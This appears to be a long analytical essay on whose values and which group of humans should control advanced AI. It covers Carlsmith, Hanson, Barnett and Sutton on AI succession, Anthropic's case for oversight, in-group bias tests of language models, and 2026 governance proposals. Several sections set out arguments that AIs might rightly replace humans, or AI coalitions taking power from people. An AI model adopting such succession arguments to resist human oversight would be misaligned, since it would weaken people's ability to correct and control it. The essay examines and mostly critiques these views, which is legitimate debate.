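People who defend human control of AI by appealing to human values should be willing to hand over control if they see good enough evidence about an AI's values. Those who appeal to membership in the human group need not be, but membership doesn't determine which humans should be in charge. Under that standard, a would-be tyrant gets a vote and a kind machine does not, but this leaves open whether the tyrant would be preferable to the machine.

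### Whether other people share my values

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone if people build it under anything like present conditions, has argued that human value is fragile. If the goals that shape the future lack just one part of it, the result could be almost worthless. Without boredom, for instance, the future might consist of one excellent experience repeated for ever. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, asks what this implies about other people. Set out in steps, the argument goes:

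1. Whoever ends up with the most power will push the future very hard towards what they want.
2. Pushing very hard towards slightly wrong goals produces something close to worthless.
3. Humans also differ in their values, and thinking for longer need not bring them together.
4. So most other humans, given that much power, would produce a future close to worthless by my standards.

Step 2 relies on extremal Goodhart. Two sets of goals can rank every familiar option the same way and still differ on the best possible option, because a powerful agent searches far beyond the familiar ones. Suppose Ruth wants as many herring as possible, and Karl wants the bay to be as it was when he was a boy. They always vote the same way at council meetings. But if Ruth had unlimited power, she would fill the bay with breeding tanks, which would appall Karl.

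Carlsmith borrows the writer Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines that share a track through a city centre and then split towards opposite suburbs. Utilitarians who want the most happiness and utilitarians who only want the least suffering both give to charity. But with enough power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss, while the second might empty it of life.

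For step 3, Carlsmith applies an argument about AI to people. Yudkowsky thinks that the world corrects false beliefs but not goals, so an AI that reflects on its goals could settle on almost anything. The same seems true of a person, at least if there are no moral facts to discover through reflection. Humans might still settle on similar goals because they have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Some of his friends would be content with a universe of people enjoying themselves inside simulations, an outcome that Yudkowsky thinks would destroy nearly all value.

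By the same reasoning, I should not trust even my future self with the universe, any more than I should trust other people, because my values may shift a little if I read a book or fall in love. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion. He thinks plenty of humans would do much better than an AI that wanted only paperclips, the standard example of a pointless goal, and he thinks the premises can be questioned in many ways.

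The argument shows that being human does not guarantee having the right values, so human values and human membership are separate grounds for human control of AI. It doesn't show that people's values differ from each other's as much as they differ from an AI's. Anyone who would trust a stranger with the future but not an AI, and who gives values as the reason, needs evidence about the size of both differences. If small differences between humans turn out to be harmless, small differences between humans and AIs might be harmless too.

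Carlsmith suspects that much of the problem is about power. People have never all had the same goals, and they live together partly because laws, rivals and elections keep any one person from remaking the world. He warns against taking much comfort from this, because many AIs with different goals could strike a bargain among themselves and leave out humans, who might have nothing to offer them.

A reader of the essay objected that the argument proves too much. If I am worse off whenever the world gains powerful agents who don't share my values, then population growth is bad for me, since each new person reduces my share of power. But hardly anyone would expect to be better off on an earth of 800 million people than on one of 8 billion. This objection works against the general principle but is weaker against the fear about AI, because new people arrive as babies, grow up among their elders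 and never become much more powerful than everyone else. The reader acknowledged this, and added that things could end badly if AIs were warlike or formed a coalition against humans.

### Neighbours who like paperclips

If people can live together without sharing goals, perhaps humans and AIs can too. Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* (Clippy is the AI that wants only paperclips) separates two fears that people often combine as a fear of AIs with "the wrong values". One is that AIs will kill people, take their property and overthrow their governments. The other is that AIs will gain power and use it to create a future that humans would find worthless.

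To isolate the second fear, he imagines humans who like paperclips. They are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding, and they spend their money on paperclips, which they stack neatly in their gardens. Most liberals would say this is their own business, just as nobody thinks the police should stop people from collecting stamps or watching bad television.

Now suppose these people are cleverer and better organised than everyone else. Through honest trade, which makes others richer too, they become more powerful than all other groups combined. Everybody keeps a secure and very large private domain, but most of the universe's resources become paperclips. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it resembles losing a race to settle empty land and would not justify the kind of force people may use against an invader.

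Because the paperclip lovers are human, readers can use the example to check their own grounds. Someone who would tolerate these people but not equally law-abiding AIs with the same hobby can't be objecting to the hobby. They must either doubt that the AIs would keep obeying the law, which is reasonable, or care that the AIs are not human.

Carlsmith applies the same test to Yudkowsky's proposal that a very advanced AI carry out whatever humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. Yudkowsky included all of humanity, not only the programmers, for reasons such as fairness and not being a jerk. Carlsmith thinks these reasons would plausibly extend to AIs if, by then, people shared the world with AIs they could wrong. If having different values were grounds for leaving AIs out, it would also be grounds for leaving out many humans. Excluding AIs because they aren't human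 would be speciesism, the charge Williams tried to answer.

Carlsmith admits that tolerance has limits. Nobody may torture children or digital minds, even in their own home. It is often unclear what belongs to whom, and no one owns the distant galaxies. A world in which everyone respected each other's property could still contain no love or joy, so people who care about such things would need enough power to preserve them.

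Tolerance also requires some agreement. Ruth and Tom can disagree about herring, but they both have to accept that the council decides and that nobody sinks anyone's boat. An AI that cared only about paperclips would respect such rules only as long as following them got it more paperclips than breaking them. Carlsmith hopes for a period in which humans and AIs have roughly comparable power, so that both benefit from cooperating. If that period ends, people will depend on the AIs having at least one particular value, which is caring about the rules for their own sake.

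So tolerance supports a narrower claim than the original one. It justifies people in defending their lives, homes and governments against a machine or a general, but it doesn't entitle humans to decide what happens to everything else.

### Whether utilitarians have a reason to prefer humans

Some people want to slow AI down for a reason that appears to have nothing to do with membership. They argue that a catastrophe that ended civilisation would destroy the value of every future life, so reducing its probability even slightly matters more than getting the benefits of new technology a few years sooner. AI might cause such a catastrophe, and delay would give researchers more time to prevent it.

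Matthew Barnett, who often criticises the case for slowing AI, thinks it relies on an unstated preference for humans. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave an empty planet, whereas AIs that replaced humanity might go on to build a civilisation across many galaxies, containing an enormous number of minds. Utilitarians who count everyone's welfare equally should regard those minds as just as important as human ones. To treat replacement by AIs like the asteroid, they need a further premise, such as that AIs would have no experiences or would have worse goals. Barnett accepts that someone could defend such a premise, but he thinks that supporters of delay seldom do, and that they are really motivated by concern for the survival of the species.

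One critic answered that the universe would be worse "by our lights" under AIs, because AIs would not care about the same things as we do. Barnett asked whether "our" referred to the speaker, the people now alive or humanity across all time, since their values differ and often conflict. He suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" in such arguments to see whether the arguments still sounded impartial.

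Barnett also pointed out that everyone now alive will die and leave the world to others, so the values of the present generation will be lost either way. His critic replied that our grandchildren will share far more of our values than AIs will, since they inherit our genes and culture. That is a good reply, but it rests on similarity, so it would favour an AI over a grandchild if the AI turned out to be more like us. Barnett expects AIs that learn from human writing to pick up many human moral ideas.

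A better answer is that the way AIs took over would be evidence about them. Another commenter argued that an AI that seizes the world by force is probably among the less worthy successors, and that a society that had deliberated for a long time could choose a better one. A utilitarian with no attachment to humans could accept this, as could one who thinks that replacing humanity would be irreversible and that it makes sense to learn more first. Barnett replied that the uncertainty is symmetrical, because AIs might be morally better than people, in which case a delay could entrench the worse party. But handing over power too early seems harder to undo than waiting too long, because people who wait can still hand it over later but probably couldn't get it back once they had.

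Other critics appealed to the wishes of people alive today, most of whom want humanity to continue. Barnett doubted that they want this very much, since they save little of their income for distant generations. As one critic noted, this is poor evidence because nobody expects their own savings to decide whether humanity survives.

Barnett also argued that people alive today might gain a great deal from AI. He supposed that AI has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a ten-year pause would cut this to 1 per cent. About 68 million people would die in each of those years. If medicine developed by AI could have saved them all, the pause would lead to 680 million deaths, or 8.3 per cent of the world's population, to remove a 1 per cent risk to everyone. On these assumptions, a pause benefits people alive today only if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points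 per year. The calculation assumes that AI would abolish death almost at once, so the real threshold is probably lower. It also leaves out people not yet born. His critic agreed that on those terms a pause could be a mistake, but expected a pause to reduce the risk by more.

Barnett seems right that impartial concern for welfare doesn't by itself favour humans, though it doesn't favour AIs either. A person who openly prefers humanity isn't relying on a utilitarian argument, so Barnett's point doesn't undermine their view.

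### Descendants or strangers

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), the economist and former AI researcher Robin Hanson argues that people have put AIs in the wrong group. He says that future AIs are "literally our descendants", but that evolution has taught humans to fear strange and powerful rivals, and they now think of AIs as hostile aliens on their way. He uses "genes" for whatever shapes the behaviour of people and their descendants, which in humans has mostly been culture for at least ten thousand years. In his view, people are giving AIs tendencies towards laughter, friendship, law and liberty, which those AIs will pass on to the AIs they help to build. He adds that natural selection favours instincts to help descendants, even strange ones.

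Hanson compares the fear of AI with a proposal to stop anyone from leaving Earth, in case people living in space one day outnumber the people at home and kill them. Once both groups exist, it may make sense to take sides. Before then, he thinks, the people in space are simply some of our descendants.

In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, written after a series of recorded conversations about AI risk, Hanson suggests that people disagree because some are more partial to "us" on a scale that runs from humans to AIs. These people also tend to think that human nature sets firm limits on change, that AIs will be selfish and good at conspiring, and that goodwill keeps the peace among humans. Hanson thinks peace depends mostly on law and competition. He takes the way these views go together as evidence that partiality lies behind them. But he grants that seeing differences can also cause partiality, and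 someone with good reasons to believe that AIs would be dangerous might hold the same views.

In an essay on the charge that people are "othering" AIs, Carlsmith reconstructs the argument behind it. According to this argument, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more violent and to have stranger values, but neither expectation is true, so the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism. The argument depends on the claim that these expectations are false, and Carlsmith thinks Hanson has not done enough to support it. An AI that does a human job well need not have human values, and laws may not protect people from AIs that hold most of the power. Some differences do warrant fear. For example, if Bob likes to murder people, his neighbours are not prejudiced when they keep him away from their children.

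Carlsmith takes more seriously Hanson's claim that human values will change enormously even without AI, mostly for reasons other than better arguments. If this is true, our distant human descendants might appal us no matter how long we thought about it. Hanson concludes that we should accept AIs as we accept these descendants, but one could as easily conclude that we should worry about both. Hanson also points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix our values. Carlsmith answers that almost anyone is glad to have the values they ended up with, and that even beings who loved suffering would be.

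The word "descendant" also covers both grounds for control. It can mean that AIs come from us, which concerns membership, or that they carry on what we care about, which concerns values. Hanson needs the second meaning to make the first attractive, since few people would feel loyal to a descendant that had inherited nothing they valued. Knowing what natural selection favours doesn't help much either, because people use contraception without thinking they have made a mistake.

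One reader, commenting on Hanson, suggested that his opponents expect AIs to have no values at all, rather than different ones, like a factory that goes on making cars after everyone has gone. If so, it would make little sense to describe the fear of AI as intolerance. Another reader, commenting on Carlsmith, defended Hanson by saying that AIs need not form a single side. Clever people could in principle join forces against everybody else, but they don't think of themselves as one group and have little to gain from doing so. The comparison is useful because AIs may also lack a group identity, but they could still each harm humans for reasons of their own without ever thinking of themselves as "we".

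### Sutton's case for succession

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist and pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, goes further than Hanson. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession to AI, or to humans whom AI has augmented, is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view about how to run the world.
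2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Step 1 is the problem of the unorganised "we" again. Even if everyone alive wanted to keep control, they would have no procedure for deciding to do so. This makes succession harder to prevent but not inevitable, because states have sometimes agreed to restrain a technology while agreeing about little else. Step 4 is also doubtful, because the cleverest people don't generally run countries. The argument also doesn't establish whether succession would be good, and Sutton accepted that some of the possible outcomes are bad.

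He had separate reasons for optimism. He described the arrival of designed minds as one of four great stages of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life, and he thought people should be proud of bringing it about. He also thought it was up to us whether to count AIs as part of humanity. We could call them our offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or decide that they are not us and be horrified.

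Patel replied that Nazis were human too, and that if we learned the next generation would be Nazis, we would not feel comfortable handing them power just because they were ours. His example shows that counting AIs as family isn't enough to decide whether to trust them. Sutton answered that most people already have little influence over the world, and that humanity's record is poor enough to make him open to change. Patel pointed out that someone unhappy with the tsar in 1900 would still have wanted to know what kind of change to expect.

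Patel and Sutton came closer to agreeing when they discussed children. Patel thought parents should raise their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm, but should not plan their careers, and that people could treat AIs similarly. Sutton doubted that there are any values everyone agrees on, but he wanted change to be voluntary rather than imposed. This is a large concession if taken seriously, since many people would presumably not volunteer to give up control. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton is now trying to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts.

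Views like Sutton's are now called "AI successionism", though the name may be misleading. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes the news site Vox, which defines AI successionists as people who believe that AI is humanity's rightful heir and should take over even if people go extinct. Torres objects that many others in Silicon Valley reject this view but still want a new kind of being to replace our biological species, provided that the new beings are "extensions of us", such as people who have uploaded their minds to computers. These people care about membership, but they define it by continuity with present humans rather than by biology. Two people could therefore both say "we should survive" even though one of them wants *Homo sapiens* to be replaced.

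Others object to succession on a third ground, self-determination, which doesn't require claiming that humans are wise or that AIs are wicked. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports a conversation with someone at a large AI company who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule everyone permanently, and who preferred this only to everyone dying. Teslo objects that even the hopeful versions of the future leave people little room to determine their own lives. A town might likewise object to a wise and generous governor from the capital, human or machine, without thinking its own council was any better. But this objection supports only the town's control over its own affairs, so like Carlsmith's tolerance, it justifies much less than human control of the whole future.

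### What Anthropic tells Claude about humanity

Companies that build AI systems now have to address these questions because they train their systems to describe themselves. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution, which it uses to train its Claude models. Much of it concerns values such as honesty and care for others. But when aims conflict, Anthropic generally wants Claude to put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the present period of AI development. Its reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values, perhaps without knowing it.

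Anthropic bases its argument for human oversight of AI on values and the difficulty of verifying them. It argues that even an AI with excellent values should accept oversight for now, because nobody can yet tell it apart from an AI with bad ones. Anthropic doesn't argue that humans should be in charge because they are human, and its argument would weaken if people found reliable ways to check an AI's values.

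Anthropic describes Claude as a new kind of entity, but one made by humans and deeply shaped by the written record of human civilisation. It writes that Claude need not feel like an outsider to that civilisation, or see humans and AIs as two opposing camps. So Claude is not human by this account, but it may still count itself part of human civilisation. This is separate from accepting the values, since an AI could do either without the other. The document records Anthropic's hopes and is not evidence of how Claude regards itself.

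### Language models and the word "we"

Tiancheng Hu, Yara Kyrychenko and colleagues tested language models for something like group bias. They had 77 models complete sentences that began with "We are" or "They are", and classified the results as positive, negative or neutral. The "We are" sentences were 93 per cent more likely to be positive, and the "They are" sentences were 115 per cent more likely to be negative. Nearly all the models trained only to continue text showed this pattern, as did some of those trained further to be helpful. Additional training on posts by political partisans strengthened the bias, and careful selection of the training text weakened it.

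This does not show that the models favour a group of their own. A model that completes "We are" is continuing a text in which "we" might be a choir, a plumbing firm or a nation. People tend to write warmly about "us", and the models have learned to write as people do, so they can write warmly about a group without belonging to it.

Walter Laurito and colleagues came closer to testing whether models favour AI. They asked models to choose between pairs of descriptions of products, research papers and films, one written by a person and the other by a language model. The models tended to choose the AI-written descriptions, and did so more often than human judges, which makes it less likely that those descriptions were simply better.

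But a preference for AI-written text could still be a preference for a style. The models may respond to sentences like those they would write, without representing the author as an AI, let alone as a fellow member of a group. Tajfel's experiment with Klee and Kandinsky had the same difficulty, because each boy believed that the others in his group shared his taste. Researchers could separate style from authorship by keeping the text fixed and varying only what they tell the model about who wrote it. If the preference followed the label, style would not explain it. Even then, the model might take the label as a sign of quality, or be imitating stories in which machines side with each other. If a model counted itself as part of a group, that should affect its behavior more widely. For instance, it might give up something it was aiming for to help another AI with different goals.

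The bias could do harm even if nothing in the model corresponds to "we". If a company uses a language model to sort job applications, and the model rates those written by a language model higher, people who write their own will lose out.

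## Which "we" should govern advanced AI

Even if humans should decide how far AI development goes, we still need to settle which humans. A company's directors, the voters of one country and everyone alive are all "we humans", and they could easily decide differently. A vote can't settle which group should decide, although it seems the fair way, because we would first need to know who is entitled to vote.

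### Voting on who may vote

Suppose Aino's village asks for a say in the harbour closure, and the town holds a ballot on whether to let the villagers vote. Of the 900 people on the town's roll, 400 are in favour and 500 against, so the villagers are excluded. But if the village's 300 adults also vote in this ballot, all in favour, the result is 700 to 500 for including them. Each result has the support of a majority of those who voted. To choose between them, the town would first have to decide whether the villagers were entitled to vote in the ballot, which raises the same question of who should be included.

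Political theorists call the question of who counts as "we" the boundary problem. The demos, the set of people entitled to take part in a collective decision, must be defined before any vote. The constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings wrote in 1956 that "the people cannot decide until somebody decides who are the people." Robert Dahl complained in *After the Revolution?* (1970) that the great writers on democracy had almost entirely neglected the question. Frederick Whelan concluded in a 1983 essay that democratic theory could not solve it.

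The economist Joseph Schumpeter was willing to let every people decide who belonged to it. Dahl objected that a ruling party's committee could then declare itself the people, vote among its own members and call the result democracy. So something other than a vote has to determine who belongs, and theorists have mostly proposed three principles for this.

Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), starts from the idea that democracy exists to protect people's interests, so everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. But who is affected depends on what the voters decide, and that depends on who votes. Goodin avoids this circularity by including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. He accepts that this would give almost everybody on earth a vote on almost everything. Robert Nozick had already made the best objection,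 which is that having a lot at stake in a decision does not always give a person a right to help make it. For example, four men who propose to the same woman have no right to vote on her answer, even though it will change all their lives.

In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008), Arash Abizadeh argues instead that a state owes a justification to everyone it forces to obey, and that they should have a part in making the rules. Since border guards use force against foreigners, he concludes that foreigners should have a say in how a state controls its borders. This principle handles the four suitors well, because the woman isn't giving them orders. It does worse with a factory whose smoke drifts into the next country, where people may fall ill even though nobody has commanded them to do anything.

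The third proposal limits the demos to people who share an identity or a culture. David Miller argued in *Democracy's Domain* (2009) that democracy works better among people who trust and identify with one another and agree on some ethical principles, because they will listen to each other and accept losing. He may well be right about which groups can govern themselves well, but his argument leaves open what they owe to outsiders. Conquest and compulsory schooling also did much to create many national identities. And if membership depends on whom people already think of as "we", a majority can exclude a minority just by not identifying with it.

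### Who gets a say in one training run

Suppose an American company wants to train a model much stronger than any in use, and somebody has to decide whether it may. Leaving aside whether AI systems could be members themselves, the principles give these answers:

| Principle | Gets a say | Gets none |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone possibly affected | Nearly everyone alive, and perhaps someone to speak for people not yet born | Hardly anybody |
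| Everyone subject to the rules | The company, its rivals and others who must obey American law, including some foreign firms | Most people abroad, even if an accident could reach them |
| People with a shared identity | Americans, if the identity is national | The rest of the world, probably including some of the company's own engineers |
| Ordinary company law | Directors and, through them, shareholders | Everybody else |

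Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey have proposed that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it, rather than equal. If a new AI model would only be a better office assistant, its makers and customers have much more at stake than a fisherman in Barbados. If it could kill everyone, he has as much at stake as anybody in California. So the case for giving people worldwide a say depends partly on how dangerous the model is, and people who disagree about that will also disagree about who should decide. They can't settle how dangerous it is by voting, because they would first have to agree on who gets to vote.

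### Amodei's "we" on the pace of AI

In public statements about governing AI, writers usually decide who counts as "we" without arguing for it. For example, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes laws to slow the most advanced AI development, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This "we" has to be something like the democratic countries, since no company can stop a foreign state. In the same sentence he adds that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", where "we" is Anthropic. In the next sentence he writes that "we need to" slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely, and this "we" seems to be the whole industry, or everyone.

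Each use of "we" is natural, as President Bush's were in 1991. But a reader can agree that the travellers should slow down without agreeing that the democracies should arrive first. It is easier to identify who would have to act, since Congress would pass the law and the leading companies would obey it. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block the training of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, and for the first 60 to 90 days a much more capable model could not help build its successors, except for safety work.

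Congressman Greg Casar wants to go further than Amodei. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes his response, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do it, so his "we" is presumably Congress. Casar and Amodei are asking the same lawmakers to act, but they disagree about priorities (how much the benefits of stronger AI are worth) and facts (whether anyone can build it safely).

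Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* covers more ground, and the group it calls "we" changes more often. It opens by saying that "we now, globally and collectively" need to get slow political institutions moving. Amodei then writes mainly about American policy, because Anthropic is an American company. In the last part, he proposes that democracies form a coalition to build AI "according to their common values", and in the final sentence he writes of benefits "we can all share". One proposal explicitly separates Americans from foreign adversaries. Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use, because he thinks nothing justifies using them against Americans, but he sees a legitimate case for using them against foreign adversaries, for example to defend a country against invasion. Most people would accept that example, but whether the ban protects a person still depends on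 where they live rather than what they have done.

### A request from people who disagree

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Its central sentence begins "We request that the U.S. government support an international effort" to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research deliberately. Here "we" means the signatories, who are asking someone else to act. A few lines earlier, they warn that AI could develop "beyond our ability to understand or control" it, where "our" could mean the engineers or all of humanity.

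The signers have less in common than "we" suggests. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take, and that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good. Sawyer signed because he thought a plan was better than panic in a crisis. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz admires the wording because it lets people sign without endorsing any particular view of the risks. People with different values can make a joint request if they agree on the next step. They don't have to claim "a shared vision", as did the governments that signed the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*.

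The signers worry mainly about the ability to act, because they say every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. This pressure could reflect either of two situations. If each company would gladly slow down provided the others did, they need assurance that the others will, and outside monitoring would help. If each would rather race ahead while the others slow down, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma and need penalties as well as monitoring. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. Common knowledge would help a lot if companies only lack assurance, but it would do very little to restrain a company that would rather race ahead.

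One signer, Christian Ryan of Anthropic, commented that "as a foreign national" he saw an American-backed effort as existential for the free world's liberties and everyone's prosperity. He presumably has no vote in American elections. Like Aino, he was asking the government of a country in which he had no right to membership to make a decision he thought he would have to live with.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, grouped AI companies and society together when he discussed slowing down in an interview that week. Hadas Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, quotes him as saying that "we may have to pace" development to "give ourselves enough time for society to harden". The companies would pace development, but "ourselves" also includes the society that would need time to harden.

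### A voice for every country

At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to begin talks on a framework for managing AI's risks. He wanted the framework ready within a year. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes him as saying "we are issuing a call from Bridgetown", where "we" means Guterres and perhaps his hosts. He went on, "Put simply, we need a common foundation for AI safety." This second "we" means those who would have to act, either the member states or the whole world.

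EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Guterres wanted countries exposed to the technology to have a voice in decisions about it. This applies Goodin's principle to countries instead of people. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 inhabitants and India more than 1.4 billion, yet each has one government representing it. Some governments also represent people who never had a chance to elect them. Giving every country a voice therefore falls short of giving one to everyone affected, though it comes much closer than including only two or three countries.

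### An American text and a Chinese one

President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI) in September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes it at length. Near the start, the signers say "we believe every company is responsible" for making its technology safe, so that Americans and everyone else have a good future. Since Trump signed too, this "we" includes the government. By the end, the accord commits "each of our companies" to the controls, a group that excludes Trump, the only signer who could have made the others comply.

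The companies also promise to make sure that their technology "behaves as intended". They decide what is intended, so they both set the standard and implement it, although the technology affects everyone. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that nobody can enforce the agreement in court, though the signers leave open turning it into law later. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

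The Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative is older, from October 2023, but it responds almost directly to the idea of a democratic coalition. The official English version says that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have equal rights to develop and use AI. It also says that "we oppose drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI. The Chinese original of that sentence has no subject, which Mandarin allows, so the translator had to supply the "we". English readers can take it to mean the Chinese government or all fair-minded countries.

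Including every social system means that a government doesn't have to be elected to count as a full member. That suits China, which is also the main target of American restrictions on advanced chips. Amodei's coalition similarly suits an American company. Each author draws the boundary of "we" where one would expect, though this doesn't show that either proposal is wrong.

Set side by side, the texts assign the three roles like this:

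| Text | Standard-setting group | Acting group | Affected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, on pacing | Unclear; Amodei weighs benefits and risks on behalf of a wider "we" | Congress, regulators and the leading companies | Everyone, including patients waiting for new treatments |
| Amodei, on policy | Democracies with "common values" | A coalition of those democracies | Its members, and the countries it denies chips |
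| *Pacing the Frontier* | The signers, who differ among themselves | The US government, with others | "Society at large" |
| Guterres | All UN member states | The same states | Everyone |
| White House Accord | The companies | The companies | "The American people and the world" |
| Chinese initiative | All governments equally | The same governments | Everyone, especially in countries short of chips |

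Only the two proposals that include all governments come close to giving the affected people a say, and then only through their governments. Nearly two hundred governments would have to agree before anyone could act on either proposal. The companies and the American government could act next week, but most of the people affected have no vote in either.

### Better values or our own side

Amodei bases his case for democratic leadership on the power AI could give a country. He writes that a country with powerful AI facing one without it could be like Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. Autocracies could also use AI to deepen repression and perhaps make it permanent. He therefore argues that the most powerful countries should be democracies, or at least that there should be strong protections against repression by AI.

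People may want a coalition of democracies to govern advanced AI because they think democracies hold the right values or because they see democracies as their side. Suppose an authoritarian government accepted every safeguard the coalition demands, and an elected member government began using AI to watch all its citizens. Someone who cares about the values should want to admit the first government and expel the second, while someone who cares about the side would hesitate to do either.

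Amodei mostly defines "we" by values. Members of his proposed coalition would have to reject AI-powered tyranny and adopt safeguards at home. Countries that are less "naturally aligned" could join if they met these standards, and ideally the whole world would. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he has also argued that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. But he explains how a country could join, not who would expel a founding member that broke the rules, and it is hard to see who could expel the United States if it did.

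*ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and doesn't make it a threat to others. As an argument about foreign threats, this has some force, since elected governments have also invaded other countries. Political scientists have found that democracies rarely fight each other, but that doesn't protect countries that aren't democracies. The objection is weaker against someone who cares about repression wherever it happens. Amodei concedes that the Chinese people are the likeliest victims of their government's AI, and if "we" includes them, that makes the case more urgent.

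The comparison of marines with swordsmen is a problem for both sides. A country without powerful AI has reason to fear any country that has it, whether or not that country's government is elected. Guterres made a related complaint that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon was concentrated in two countries and a few companies, and he did not exempt the country that is a democracy.

A better defence of democratic leadership is that democracies can correct their mistakes, so they depend less on having the right values from the start. Elections, courts and newspapers let people find a government's mistakes and remove those who made them, which matters a great deal when nobody knows how AI should be governed. But only a country's own voters can remove its government. Americans can vote out Congress over a bad AI law, while Barbadians harmed by the same law can only object publicly. Accountability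 to their own voters is therefore a strong reason for democracies to govern the companies on their own territory, but a much weaker reason for them to decide for everyone else.

Defenders can reply that somebody will set the pace in any case. If the choice is between Washington and Beijing, outsiders too may be safer with a government that its voters can remove. This is probably the best argument for Amodei's side, but it assumes there are only two choices, and he wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks him whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. If Amodei said yes, his objection to pausing would be that rivals would keep going, which is a coordination problem. If he said no, his objection would be about the benefits of AI, and no treaty with China could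 resolve it.

### Two camps and the same companies

Researchers who worry about AI have long quarrelled over whether to concentrate on harms that are already happening, such as biased software, surveillance and bad working conditions, or on future disasters, up to human extinction. Members of the first camp have accused the second of distracting the public, and have been accused in turn of missing the larger danger.

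In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter was mostly about the future, and its signers insisted that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the harms of language models, replied within days. They accused the signers of spreading fear and hype and of ignoring the companies' present exploitation of workers and data. They also said they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including marking media as AI-generated, and had proposed some of them in 2021. Both groups wanted public rules for the companies instead of letting them decide by themselves.

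Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve large computer science conferences and found that over 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. This pattern is consistent with group identity, but it doesn't show hostility, because people also write papers with colleagues who know the same methods.

The two camps disagree partly about facts. If AI systems will never be powerful enough to overthrow anyone, money spent on preventing an overthrow is wasted, whatever one's priorities. The camps also compete for money and public attention, but researchers can test whether warnings about catastrophe distract people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more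 worried about catastrophes but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more throughout. The experiments did not test whether such warnings affect where funders put their money.

Group identity probably explains some of the bitterness, though nobody yet knows how much. Researchers could test this by adapting Geoffrey Cohen's experiments with political parties. They could show members of both camps the same proposal, such as a duty to report serious incidents, and vary only which camp seems to have written it. If members' support changed with the supposed author, they would be following their groups, as Cohen's students did.

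By late 2026, some proposals no longer fit the old division. Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations* reports a speech in which Guterres discussed both possible existential threats and AI deepening inequality between rich and poor countries. Amodei writes about both job losses and loss of control. Two left-wing politicians, whom one might have expected in the other camp, proposed the bill to outlaw superintelligent AI.

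### What the remedies would repair

Public deliberation means bringing ordinary people together, giving them information and time, and asking what they want. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Their rules overlapped by roughly half with those Anthropic had written. So deliberation can close a gap in values, at least by showing a company where its priorities differ from other people's. It does little to settle who belongs to the "we", because the organisers choose whom to invite, in this case only Americans. The participants also had no power to act, and the organisers asked them how a model should behave but not whether to train it.

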